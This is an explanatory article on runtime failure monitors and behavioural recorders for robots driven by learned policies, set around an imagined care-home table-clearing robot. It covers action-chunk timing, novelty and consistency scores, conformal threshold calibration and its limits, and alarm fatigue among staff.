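# Runtime anomaly detection and behavioural logging for deployed robots

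## What a monitor and a recorder can see of a running robot

Runtime anomaly detection uses software that runs alongside a working robot and raises an alarm when the robot's situation or behaviour looks wrong. Behavioural logging means recording what the robot's sensors measured, what its software decided and what its motors did, so that people can later work out how an incident happened. Both deal with unintended behaviour, which is anything a robot does that its developer or user did not intend, even if the task succeeds.

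Older industrial robots follow rules that engineers wrote. Newer ones use a policy, a program learned mostly from recorded human demonstrations, to turn observations into actions. The largest policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that changes in the shape and position of objects, the lighting, and even the phrasing of the instruction still disrupt them. Kojima, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* that an emergency stop button handles most problems in a closed factory. They are more worried about homes, cafés and nursing care, where robots and people come into physical contact.

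### One second at the table

This section's example is an imaginary two-armed robot that clears tables after lunch in a care home. Its design follows a real system that Shi, Ichter and colleagues tested on table clearing (*Hi Robot*, 2025), and its timings are close to published ones. Today's instruction is to take away people's dishes only if they have finished eating.

At the start of the second, three cameras deliver images, and sensors measure the positions of the joints and grippers. A planner, here a language model that also accepts images, turns the instruction and the images into a short command such as "pick up the blue bowl". Shi and colleagues rerun their planner every second, or immediately if somebody speaks to the robot. The policy then takes the command, the images and the joint readings and outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions. π0.5, the VLA in *RoboQuest*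 (2026), outputs 20 actions at a time, enough for one second of movement. Each action is a list of numbers that specify, among other things, how far to shift and turn the gripper and whether to open or close it.

An earlier model, described in *π0* (2024), takes 73 milliseconds to compute a chunk on a desktop graphics card: 14 to encode three images, 32 to process the whole observation and 27 for the ten refinement steps that turn random noise into movements. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 300 milliseconds for VLAs. Suppose the care-home robot takes 100 milliseconds and executes ten actions from each chunk before switching to a new one.

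The cameras take images at 0 ms, while the arms are still finishing the previous chunk. The chunk based on these images is ready at 100 ms. Its first two actions are already out of date, so the robot skips them and executes the next ten, which takes until 600 ms. The cameras take new images at 500 ms, and the chunk based on those takes over at 600 ms. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu et al., 2026) gives a formula for the average age of the information behind an action under this schedule: (H − 1)/2 + L steps, where H is the number of actions executed per chunk and L is the computing delay in steps. With 50 ms steps, the average age here is (10 − 1)/2 + 2 = 6.5 steps, or 325 ms. The worst case matters more for safety. If a resident reaches for the bowl just after the cameras take their images at 0 ms, the arm's commands don't reflect her hand until 600 ms.

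The motor controllers sit below the policy and drive each joint towards its commanded position. In the middle of a chunk, they are the only part that responds to a disturbance. As *Neuro Inspired Robotics* stresses, they hold the commanded position even when they shouldn't, so the arm resists if the resident pushes it away.

Real systems use different timings. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sends 30 commands a second and targets three predictions a second. Each prediction is a chunk of 50 actions, so newer predictions replace most of a chunk before it reaches the motors.

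### Four places to tap the loop

A runtime monitor, the software that watches the robot and can raise an alarm, has four places to take its signal from.

A novelty detector monitors the robot's inputs by scoring how unfamiliar the camera images are. Building one requires only normal or successful data. In one common design, an encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the detector measures how far that list is from those of past successful rollouts (a rollout is one attempt at a task from start to finish). The main advantage is that the detector can compute this score before the policy has computed anything, but the score contains no information about what the robot will do.

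A probe is a small classifier that reads a policy's internal features while the policy runs. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies this method to π0.5 to detect whether a task has gone off course without running a second large model. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which a care home renting a sealed product may not have.

A monitor can check two outputs, the plan and the chunk of actions. A guardrail can block a plan such as "pick up the knife" before an arm moves. The monitor can also compare successive chunks where they overlap. The care-home robot's chunks from 0 ms and 500 ms both contain actions for the period from 500 to 1,000 ms, and those actions should agree. Agia's method, STAC, samples many chunks at each step and measures how much their distribution has shifted since the previous step. It uses many samples because a policy may have two good ways of doing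 something, so two single samples can differ even when nothing is wrong.

The last place a monitor can check is the physical result, meaning where the joints and the bowl ended up. A vision-language model can judge from the video so far whether the task is progressing. Checking here gives the best view of the outcome, but later than checking anywhere else.

Some monitors combine data from more than one tap. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses both the current image and the proposed action chunk, because a scene can look normal even when the chunk about to run will wreck it. The monitor predicts a compact numerical description of the scene after the chunk has run and scores that description for risk. Unlike a novelty detector, it needs failed rollouts for training.

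### Unfamiliar, erratic, failed, unwanted

People use "anomaly" for at least four different things, and a good deal of confusion about what monitors can do comes from that.

The home has bought tablecloths with large red poppies on them, and no training image contained anything similar. The robot clears the table without trouble, but the situation is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that the field has no agreed precise definition of OOD. They use "anomaly detection" for deciding whether a single input is unlike the training data, and researchers usually use "anomaly" in this sense.

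A robot can act erratically when, for example, a glass stands between its gripper and the bowl. If one action chunk moves the arm left around the glass and the next moves it right, the arm jitters in front of the glass.

A robot can fail a task even when its successive action chunks agree with each other throughout. For example, the gripper may close a centimetre short of the bowl, travel smoothly to the bin and open over it, holding nothing. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) defines failure as not completing the task within the time limit, and most laboratory tests use a similar definition.

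A robot can competently do a task that nobody wanted. For example, it might remove a resident's half-full plate without spilling anything when she had only put down her fork to talk to her neighbour. Shi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the laboratory, where a policy running without a separate planner often went back to clearing everything on the table when they had asked for only some of it to be cleared.

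A monitor can check whether the robot's inputs are unfamiliar, whether its motion commands are erratic, and whether the result fails to meet a written goal. All three checks may miss the error when a robot clears away a half-full plate against the resident's wishes, because the images are ordinary, the motion is smooth, and the table is clear. The written goal did not match what the resident wanted, and a monitor can detect that mismatch only if somebody has given it a description of what she wanted.

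Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of failure in general. Agia's dissertation, which retells the 2024 study, reports a simulated box-closing task with boxes of sizes outside the training range. The policy still succeeded in 41% of those rollouts, and all three detectors based on image or scene similarity raised an alarm on every successful one. On another task, pushing a T-shaped block into place, a similarity detector did well because the unfamiliar states happened to be the ones where the policy failed. Sinha and colleagues note the opposite problem, that a model may do badly on rare inputs even when nothing about the world has changed since training.

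Unwanted successes can also distort a monitor's calibration. In the box-closing task, the policy sometimes shut the box but damaged the lids. Agia, Sinha and colleagues advise keeping such rollouts out of the calibration set, which is used to set the alarm threshold, because otherwise the detector would treat damaged lids as normal. They filtered out unacceptable successes by hand. This works when a person can recognise the damage on sight, but it is harder to judge whether a resident has finished her lunch.

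### Counting errors over 100 rollouts

Suppose the robot clears 100 tables, succeeds at 80 and fails at 20, and the monitor does this (the numbers are invented):

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Task succeeded | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts with an alarm, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. A miss is a failure, or other unintended behaviour, without an alarm. Here the monitor missed 4 of the 20 failures, or 20%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures with an alarm and the share of successes without one, which here is (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy because a monitor that never raises an alarm would be right about 80 of these 100 rollouts, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

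A monitor's false-alarm rate is different from the share of its alarms that are false. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 8 of the 24 alarms, or a third, are false. If the robot improved until it failed at only 2 tables in 100, and the monitor's two rates stayed the same, about 86% of alarms would be false. As the robot improves, each alarm is less likely to signal a real failure, and staff will probably stop responding if six in seven alarms are false.

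Detection time is how far into a rollout the alarm comes, as a fraction of the rollout's maximum length. Papers differ in how they count misses. Agia, Sinha and colleagues time the first alarm in a failed rollout, which leaves out misses. Liu and colleagues average over all failed rollouts and count each miss as 1. If the 16 alarms in the table came on average 40% of the way through, the first convention gives 0.40 and the second gives (16 × 0.4 + 4 × 1) / 20 = 0.52.

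A short detection time alone doesn't show that a monitor is good, since one that always raises an alarm at the start would have the shortest time possible. In Liu and colleagues' tests with π0, the fastest monitor was Diff-DAgger, which uses the policy's own training error to measure uncertainty. Its average detection time was 0.163, but its balanced accuracy was only 53%. Liu and colleagues therefore rank monitors by a combined score, in which each caught failure counts for less the later the alarm comes. The monitor in the table would score (0.48 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.69.

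All these figures depend on which runs were labelled "succeeded". If the monitor had raised an alarm when the robot took the half-full plate, the usual scoring would have counted it as a false alarm, because that run was labelled a success.

### Acting in time, keeping the facts

An alarm is useful only if it leaves time for a fallback, such as stopping, retreating or calling a person. How much time there is depends on the problem. An arm jittering beside a glass needs a response within a chunk or two, while a robot that has stalled in front of the table can wait. Agia therefore uses the fast comparison of chunks to detect erratic motion and a vision-language model to detect lack of progress. The model he used, GPT-4o, took 14 seconds on average to answer, during which the care-home robot would get through 28 chunks. Newer models may well be faster.

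Checking every chunk before it runs would close that gap, but it adds delay if the robot has to wait for the check. Wen and colleagues found that when objects moved at 10 centimetres a second, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one simulated task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Delay would only slow the robot down at a table where nothing moves, but in a dining room full of people it could cause some of the failures the monitor is meant to prevent.

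A recorder has no such deadline. It can log all four signals for a person to judge days later, when they can ask the resident whether she had finished. This is the idea behind the ethical black box, a proposed flight recorder for robots. But the recorder must be attached to the right places beforehand. Video of the lost plate shows that the robot took it, but only the planner's logged command can show whether the planner chose the wrong plate or the policy reached for one the planner had not named. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in San Francisco, in which a robotaxi's perception software misclassified the situation, its planning software then began to pull over instead of staying put, and the car dragged a pedestrian. An investigator with only a record of the car's movements could not have separated the two errors.

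There are several kinds of evidence on how well monitors and recorders work. A proof covers every robot that meets its assumptions, while laboratory rollouts give measured error rates only for the few robots and tasks tested. Specifications and staged accidents can show whether a record would be enough to reconstruct an event. Real incidents show what goes wrong in service, but seldom how often. The law determines which records are required.

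## What can be proved about false alarms and missed failures

A typical monitor computes a single score that rises as the robot's situation or behaviour looks less like a normal success, and it sounds an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to choose a threshold that provably limits the false-alarm rate. The proof works for any score, even one that can't distinguish failures from successes, and the scores don't have to follow any particular distribution. However, new rollouts must resemble the calibration rollouts in a precise sense, and a working robot seldom meets that condition for long.

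### Setting a threshold from 19 lunches

Suppose the care home will accept an alarm on at most 5% of successful rollouts. Statisticians write this level as α, so α = 0.05. The engineers let the robot clear tables until they have 19 successful rollouts that played no part in building the monitor. This separation gives the method its full name, split conformal prediction. The engineers then take three steps:

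1. For each rollout, they note the highest score the monitor gave at any moment.
2. They sort the 19 maxima from smallest to largest.
3. They take the value at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of rollouts.

Here (19 + 1) × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used these numbers.

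To prove this, suppose we add a 20th successful rollout from the same conditions. Its maximum score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 maxima, and the alarm sounds only if it ranks highest, so the probability of a false alarm is 1 in 20. This probability applies to the whole rollout because a score crosses a fixed threshold at some moment only if its maximum does.

By the same argument, a calibration set of n rollouts cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1/(n + 1). With 10 rollouts and α = 0.05, the formula gives 11 × 0.95 = 10.45, which rounds up to rank 11, but there are only 10 maxima. If the engineers set the threshold at the largest of these, a new successful rollout will exceed it with probability 1/11, or 9.1%.

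Experiments on real robots run into this limit. Agia calibrated a monitor for a chair-pushing robot on 10 successful rollouts and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their scores. The threshold could be no higher than the largest of the ten scores, so the lowest false-alarm rate that could be guaranteed was 9.1%. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) also used 10 calibration rollouts for each of its two real-world tasks, and averaged its results over ten levels of α from 10% down to 1%, of which only the 10% level could be guaranteed with so few rollouts.

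The "+ 1" in the formula matters most when rollouts are scarce. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a monitor that omits this correction, and so treats its error level as approximate. With 10 rollouts and α = 10%, the uncorrected rule picks the ninth-smallest value, which a new success exceeds with probability 2/11, or 18%. With 50 rollouts and α = 5%, the uncorrected figure is 5.9%, close to the 5% target.

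### What the 5% refers to

The bound covers an alarm at any point during a new successful rollout from the same distribution as the calibration rollouts. It is an average in two ways.

The guarantee is an average over calibration sets. Some sets of 19 lunches happen to be uneventful, which makes the threshold too low. If one successful rollout in ten has a maximum score above some level, the chance that all 19 calibration maxima fall below that level is 0.9 to the power of 19, or 13.5%. So about one care home in seven that followed the procedure would get a monitor with a true false-alarm rate above 10%. A home would need 59 successful rollouts, with the threshold set at their largest maximum score, to be 95% confident that its own rate was at most 5%.

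It also averages over the mix of jobs in the calibration set. If four-fifths of the rollouts involve plates and one-fifth involve glasses, an overall rate of 5% could mean 1.25% on plates and 20% on glasses. Separate limits for plates and glasses require a separate calibration set for each.

The proof also assumes that the monitor was not trained on the calibration rollouts. Römer and colleagues trained their novelty detector on the same successful rollouts they used to set its threshold. They acknowledge that the proof strictly requires separate sets, but report that sharing one worked well in their experiments. The detector may give lower novelty scores to rollouts it was trained on than to new ones, which would make the threshold too low.

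### Why successes say nothing about misses

A monitor could ignore the robot entirely and use a random number, drawn once per rollout, as its score. Calibrated on 19 successes, it would have a valid 5% limit on false alarms but catch only about 5% of failures. The proof applies equally to this monitor and an excellent one because it uses only the scores of successful rollouts, which contain no information about how high the scores of failed rollouts will be. Römer and colleagues say that a bound on misses would need failure data, which their method does not use.

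Training a monitor on failures doesn't by itself bound the rate of missed failures. The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) learns from both failed and successful rollouts, but its threshold comes from the successful ones alone, so its guarantee covers only false alarms.

Engineers who have held out labelled failures can reverse the procedure to limit missed failures. They take the maximum score from each of 19 failed rollouts and set the threshold just below the smallest. A new failure of the same kind will then go unnoticed at most 5% of the time. However, the two procedures may require different thresholds. If the highest success scored 0.62 and the lowest failure 0.48, the false-alarm limit requires a threshold of at least 0.62 and the miss limit requires one below 0.48. No threshold meets both limits, so the engineers need a score that better separates failures from successes.

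They can also keep the threshold they set using the successes and count how many failures it catches. If it catches 20 out of 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Both methods apply only to failures like the ones in the set. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows six ways one policy failed to put a square on a peg: it never picked the square up, dropped it early, dropped it late, or left it on the peg at one of three wrong tilts. A robot in a dining room can fail in many more ways. Engineers can stage failures to fill the gaps, as Huang and colleagues did for 230 of their 320 test failures, but a bound computed from staged failures holds only for staged failures.

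### Three shapes of threshold

To avoid false alarms, a constant threshold has to be above the highest score in a normal rollout. Suppose the score is usually about 0.2 while the arm reaches for a bowl and 0.6 while the gripper closes on it, and the threshold is 0.7. A score of 0.5 during the reach would be very unusual but would not raise an alarm.

A conformal band fixes this by letting the threshold follow the normal course of the score. *Foresight* (2026) calculates the average score μ(t) over the calibration rollouts at each time step t, and a measure of the scores' spread, σ(t). For each rollout, it then finds the largest deviation above the average, (score − μ(t)) / σ(t), at any time. The threshold is μ(t) + q × σ(t), where q is the (1 − α) quantile of these largest deviations. The ranking argument still applies because each rollout contributes only one number.

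The proof holds exactly only if the average and spread come from different rollouts from the ones the engineers rank. *Foresight* uses the same rollouts for both, and the uncorrected quantile, so its level is approximate. Römer and colleagues split their calibration set in two, which is sound, but 10 rollouts then leave only 5 to rank, and the lowest level that can be proved with 5 is 1/6, or 17%. Huang and colleagues kept all 19 rollouts for ranking by taking the normal course of the score from the human demonstrations. Another weakness of a band is that it compares rollouts by elapsed time. If the robot waits ten seconds for a resident to move her elbow, its score is then compared with values from a later stage of the task.

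The per-moment quantile has no such guarantee. Engineers set a separate threshold for each time step, at the score that 95% of the calibration rollouts stay below. That allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at every step. With 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Scores at neighbouring moments are similar, so the real figure is somewhere between 5% and 64%, and the calibration doesn't control where. When Römer and colleagues tried all three shapes, the per-moment version raised false alarms on 35% of successful rollouts, against 13% to 16% for the other two, though it also caught the most failures.

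### Two monitors on one robot

Engineers often want to combine two monitors. If the alarm sounds only when both monitors fire, the combined false-alarm rate can't exceed that of either one, because every combined alarm is also an alarm from each. If the alarm sounds when either fires, the combined rate is at most the sum of the two rates. Both bounds hold even if the monitors aren't independent.

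Misses behave in the opposite way. The table considers two monitors, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. One misses 10% of failures and the other misses 20%. The ranges show the possible results, which depend on how much the monitors' errors overlap.

| Alarm sounds when | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| both monitors fire | 0–5% | 20–30% |
| either monitor fires | 5–10% | 0–10% |

Agia's results on simulated box closing come close to the worst case for the second row. His comparison of successive action chunks raised false alarms on 6% of successful rollouts, and GPT-4o, watching the video, raised them on 9%. When either monitor could raise the alarm, the rate was 13%, so their false alarms were mostly on different rollouts. He accepts the increase because he assigns a different type of failure to each monitor, and requiring both to raise an alarm would miss most of the failures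 that either catches alone. When Huang and colleagues monitored a surgical task from two camera views, requiring an alarm from both views cut detection from 96.2% to 45.6%.

Engineers who want to use the either-monitor rule with a total false-alarm rate of 5% can calibrate each monitor at 2.5%. That takes at least 39 successful rollouts, since 1/(39 + 1) is 2.5%. They can use fewer rollouts if they put both scores on a common scale, using separate data, and treat the higher of the two at each moment as a single score. One calibration with 19 rollouts then covers both monitors. This works only if both monitors output a score. A language model that answers "ok" or "failure" produces no score to rank, so engineers have to measure its false-alarm rate by counting false alarms.

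### When new rollouts stop resembling old ones

All these proofs assume that calibration rollouts and new successful rollouts are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together in any order would not change their joint distribution. Independent rollouts under constant conditions are exchangeable.

Moments within a rollout aren't exchangeable, because each camera image closely resembles the one before. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, explain that reducing each rollout to a single number avoids this problem, since only whole rollouts then need to be exchangeable. They add that changes in the environment, operator behaviour, hardware wear or sensor readings break exchangeability between rollouts, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold in deployment when these occur.

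Several changes in the care home could break exchangeability. Worn gripper pads might let bowls slip slightly before the grip tightens, and a camera that has slowly shifted on its mount would change every image. A new dining room changes the light and the furniture, and new staff may stack the plates differently. A software update to the policy also breaks exchangeability, even if it improves the robot, because the calibration rollouts came from the old policy. Human demonstrations cannot replace rollouts by the policy itself. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the typical peak score was 2.2% to 8.4% lower on successful policy rollouts than on demonstrations.

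It is hard to predict how much a change in setting will degrade a detector. Xu and colleagues moved a simulated camera up 10 centimetres mid-task, and thresholds from the original setting still worked well. On real robots, they tried a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, and a green towel when the policy had seen only white and grey ones. With the original thresholds, most of their detectors got worse, and in some cases flagged nearly every successful rollout. Xu and colleagues point out that many of these successes were slow or jerky, and that people might reasonably count them as failures. Even so, the nominal 5% limit did not predict how often the alarm would sound.

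A change can also lower the scores. If an update makes the robot's normal motion smoother, the old threshold is higher than necessary. The detector then raises fewer false alarms but misses more failures, and this is unlikely to prompt complaints.

The condition is even harder to meet with general-purpose policies, because their main appeal is that they attempt tasks they were not trained on. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates on successes at familiar tasks and tests on unfamiliar ones. It acknowledges that exchangeability then holds only approximately, and describes this as standard practice. The theorem does not specify how far the false-alarm rate may differ from 5% when exchangeability is only approximate.

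### Repairing the guarantee

The most direct remedy is to recalibrate, as Xu and colleagues did by building a separate band for each changed setting from successful rollouts in that setting. This takes the most attempts where the robot fails most often. At a success rate of 40%, collecting 19 successes takes about 48 attempts, and the monitor has no valid threshold until they are complete.

Collecting the data during normal service is cheaper, but if an alarm stops the robot, the data are biased because nobody learns whether the stopped rollout would have succeeded. If the engineers recalibrate on completed rollouts only, the highest-scoring successes are missing, so the new threshold is lower than the old one and the next round excludes still more successes. To prevent this, they would have to let a random sample of flagged rollouts continue under supervision.

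Weighted methods reuse old rollouts when conditions change. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* that a form of the guarantee still holds if each calibration example is weighted by how common its conditions are now relative to before. Suppose 30 of 40 calibration lunches took place in daylight and 10 under lamps, and in winter half of all lunches are under lamps. Each daylight rollout then gets a weight of 2/3 and each lamplit one a weight of 2. The 40 weighted rollouts provide about as much information as 30 unweighted ones, so the threshold is less certain. The method needs the correct weights, which are difficult to estimate from raw camera images. It also needs some calibration examples of the new conditions, so it can't adapt a monitor to poppy tablecloths if the calibration set contains none.

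Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting α while the robot is in service. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) gives a rule of this type. In the care-home monitor, the rule would lower α after every false alarm and raise it after every success without an alarm. If the target is 5%, each increase would be one-nineteenth the size of each decrease. The false-alarm rate then approaches 5% over a long period, however conditions change. But the rate could still be well above 5% for a week after the move to a new dining room, and somebody has to establish after each alarm whether it was false.

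*Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2003) develops sequential tests of whether exchangeability still holds. They work like a series of fair bets. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, before seeing the score of each successful rollout, bets that it will rank unusually high among all the earlier ones. If the rollouts are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, and the bets gain nothing on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. A stake of 20 is therefore good evidence that something has changed and that the threshold needs recalibrating.

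Such a test can run for years without exceeding its allowed probability of a false alarm, unlike an ordinary significance test repeated every week. It detects a shift only after enough affected rollouts, which can mean hundreds if the shift is small. It also cannot detect a change that leaves the monitor's score the same, so both the monitor and the test would miss a new kind of failure with an ordinary score.

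### Thirty alarms a day

Suppose all the assumptions hold and the monitor performs as guaranteed. A group of care homes runs 500 rollouts a day, of which 1% fail. The monitor detects 90% of failures and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

There are 5 failures a day, and the monitor catches 4.5 of them on average. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 495 successes, or about 25 a day. Staff therefore get about 29 alarms a day, of which about 15% (4.5 / 29.25) are real.

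For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 4.5 / 495, or 1 in 110. Certifying that rate takes at least 109 successful calibration rollouts. The calculation assumes the monitor would still catch 90% of failures at the higher threshold, which it probably wouldn't.

*Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes an experiment in which alarms interrupted volunteers as they worked on another task. Most volunteers responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real. If care-home staff did the same, they would act on about 15% of alarms, with no way of knowing which ones mattered. Of the day's 5 failures, the monitor would still detect 4.5, but staff would respond to only about 0.7.

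False alarms also affect how people respond when no alarm sounds. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had people do a tracking task while an imperfect automatic aid watched a second system for them. Aids prone to false alarms hurt overall performance more than aids prone to misses. False alarms made people less ready to act on an alarm and less ready to trust the aid when it was quiet, whereas misses seemed to reduce only their trust in the aid when it was quiet. Both experiments used laboratory tasks, and care staff who have to walk across a dining room to check on a robot may well lose patience sooner.

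How much a false alarm matters depends on the fallback it triggers, so one robot can sensibly have two thresholds. It can pause for two seconds at the 5% threshold and call a person only at a much stricter one. The pause works whether or not people trust the alarm, and 25 unnecessary pauses a day add up to less than a minute.

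## Laboratory tests of novelty detectors on single-skill robot policies

Conformal calibration can limit false alarms for any score, but a monitor needs a good score to catch many failures. Researchers have tested many scores on single-skill policies, each of which learns one task, such as stacking blocks or folding a towel. Most of these monitors are novelty detectors, so they need no failed rollouts.

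The idea predates today's policies. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) had a robot steer using a network that predicted collisions from camera images. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct familiar images, and made the robot drive more cautiously whenever this network reconstructed the current image badly.

### Scoring how familiar the view is

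Xu and colleagues built FAIL-Detect, a system that can use several scores. The score that did best, logpZO, starts from the observation O, a list of numbers that combines the encoded camera images with the robot's joint readings. The list has 274 numbers on one of their simulated tasks and 6,732 on a real one.

The engineers train a network f to turn familiar observations into random noise. For each training example they draw a list of random numbers Z, pick a point somewhere on the straight line from O to Z, and teach the network to output the direction of the line, Z − O. When the robot is running, the network takes a single step from the new observation, and the score is the squared length of the result:

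Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Ẑ‖²

The 0 means the network is at the start of the line. A familiar observation should end up near the centre of the noise and get a low score. The network's output is unreliable for an unfamiliar observation, which usually ends up further out.

If the noise is independent of the observation and averages zero, the network's best output at the start of the line is −O, which would give a score of exactly zero. So logpZO in effect measures how far the network's output is from −O, and this error tends to be largest where the network had no training examples.

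Random network distillation (RND) uses the same principle more directly. The engineers create a network g with random weights and freeze it. They then train a second network f to imitate g on data from successful rollouts. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

score = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The outputs of g are arbitrary targets, and f can match them only on inputs like those it was trained on. The poppy tablecloths were not in f's training data, so when they appear, f's output diverges from g's.

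Xu and colleagues feed RND both the observation and the action chunk, while Römer and colleagues feed it only the observation, after the policy's own image encoder has processed it. Römer and colleagues found this much better than using raw images, in which visual noise can cause false alarms. The encoder has learned to discard details that don't help the policy with its task.

### Scoring how settled the actions are

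Two other scores ignore the images and look at the action chunks. For the period that two successive batches of sampled chunks both cover, STAC measures the distance D between the two sets of actions. One way to calculate D is the maximum mean discrepancy:

D² = (average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

The similarity of two samples is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If both batches come from the same distribution, the distance D is close to 0. STAC adds up these distances from the start of the rollout and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The sum lets it detect a slight but constant jitter as well as a single sudden change of direction.

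*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* describes Sentinel, a system that combines STAC with a vision-language model. The model receives a description of the task, the video so far, the elapsed time and the time limit, and outputs "ok" or "failure".

FIPER, Römer and colleagues' system, uses action-chunk entropy instead. It also samples many chunks, but from a single planning step. For each future moment in the chunk, it divides the space around the gripper into cells and calculates the share p of samples in each cell. The entropy for that moment is −Σ p log₂ p, and the score is the sum of these entropies over the chunk.

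When the glass stands between the gripper and the bowl, 16 of 32 sampled chunks might go left and 16 right. If each group stays within one cell, the entropy is 1 bit. If the 32 chunks are instead spread evenly over eight cells, the entropy is 3 bits. The left-or-right case may well have the larger variance because its two groups are far apart, even though its chunks follow two clear plans and the evenly spread chunks follow none.

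Entropy and STAC's distance react differently when the policy's samples converge on one action. For example, if half the samples go left and half go right at one planning step, and all go left at the next, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0 but STAC's distance rises sharply, even though nothing is wrong.

Generating so many samples takes time. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* describes the computation STAC needs as negligible, but Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step with 256 samples, compared with 0.04 seconds for logpZO on the same task. The care-home robot switches to a new chunk every half second, so it would be almost three chunks ahead by the time the score arrived.

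### Scoring whether the scene changes as expected

A world model is a network that predicts the next observation from recent observations and actions. If it has been trained only on normal operation, its prediction error can serve as a novelty score. Ward and colleagues also tried an uncertainty score. Their model predicts a range for each feature of the next camera images, and the score is the average width of those ranges. Unlike the prediction error, this score is available before the next image arrives. Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor is also built on a world model.

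A detector can also track a graph whose nodes are objects in the scene and whose links are relations such as "bowl on table" or "gripper holds bowl". It compares changes in the graph with those in successful rollouts. If "gripper holds bowl" disappears and "bowl in bin" doesn't follow, the robot has probably dropped the bowl. Such an alarm is easy for staff to understand. However, the detector depends on other software to recognise the objects and relations, and a link that flickers because an arm briefly hides the bowl could cause a false alarm. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* notes that earlier symbolic monitors of this kind assumed the robot had several types of sensor, such as touch as well as vision.

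### Nuts, hammers and towels

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores. Six were learned, including logpZO and RND. The other three were computed without training a new network: the smoothness of the planned movement, the distance from the current observation to the nearest cluster of training observations, and STAC.

The simulated tasks were to put a square nut on a rod, pass a hammer from one arm to the other, move a can between bins, and assemble a frame for hanging tools. Each task had an ordinary version and one in which the camera moved mid-task. Two measures of accuracy across these eight settings gave 16 comparisons. For the main set of policies, calibration used 747 to 989 successful rollouts per task, far more than most robot owners could collect.

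logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 of the 16 comparisons and came first in 9 or 10 (the paper gives both figures). RND was in the top three in 10 and STAC in 9. The clustering score managed only 3. Computed scores did worse when conditions were ordinary. On the nut task, STAC and the clustering score let most rollouts pass as successes, because their values for failed and successful rollouts overlapped. They did better after the camera moved, possibly because unfamiliar conditions make a policy's failures more jittery and easier to tell from success.

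The two real-world tasks used a two-armed robot. In the first, the robot had to fold a red towel twice and push it to the corner of the table. In some rollouts, a person pulled the towel back after the first fold. In the second, the robot had to stand a fallen cup upright and wipe up the spill. The calibration sets contained at most about 30 successful rollouts. logpZO ranked first in 7 of 12 comparisons and in the top three in 9. Xu and colleagues left STAC out because it was too slow to run on the robot.

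The best balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages use whichever score performed best in each setting, so an engineer who has to choose one score in advance can't expect to do as well. Even 76% is modest, since a monitor with that balanced accuracy could miss 24% of failures and raise false alarms on 24% of successes.

The alarms often came when a person could see the problem. The logpZO score jumped when the nut slipped out of the gripper, when both arms let go of the hammer, and when the second fold of the towel failed. In these cases the alarm came too late to prevent the mistake, but before a successful rollout would normally have ended, so the robot still had time to stop.

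### What one more caught failure costs

FIPER combines RND on observations with action-chunk entropy. It sums each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Römer and colleagues reasoned that a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and can be briefly uncertain during a successful rollout, but that unfamiliarity and uncertainty together usually indicate failure.

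FIPER was tested in five environments. The three simulated tasks were sorting two blocks into boxes of matching colours, stacking blocks, and pushing a T-shaped block into place. The two real tasks were folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table. Each simulated task used 50 successful rollouts and 300 to 800 test rollouts, while each real task used 10 successful rollouts and 20 test rollouts.

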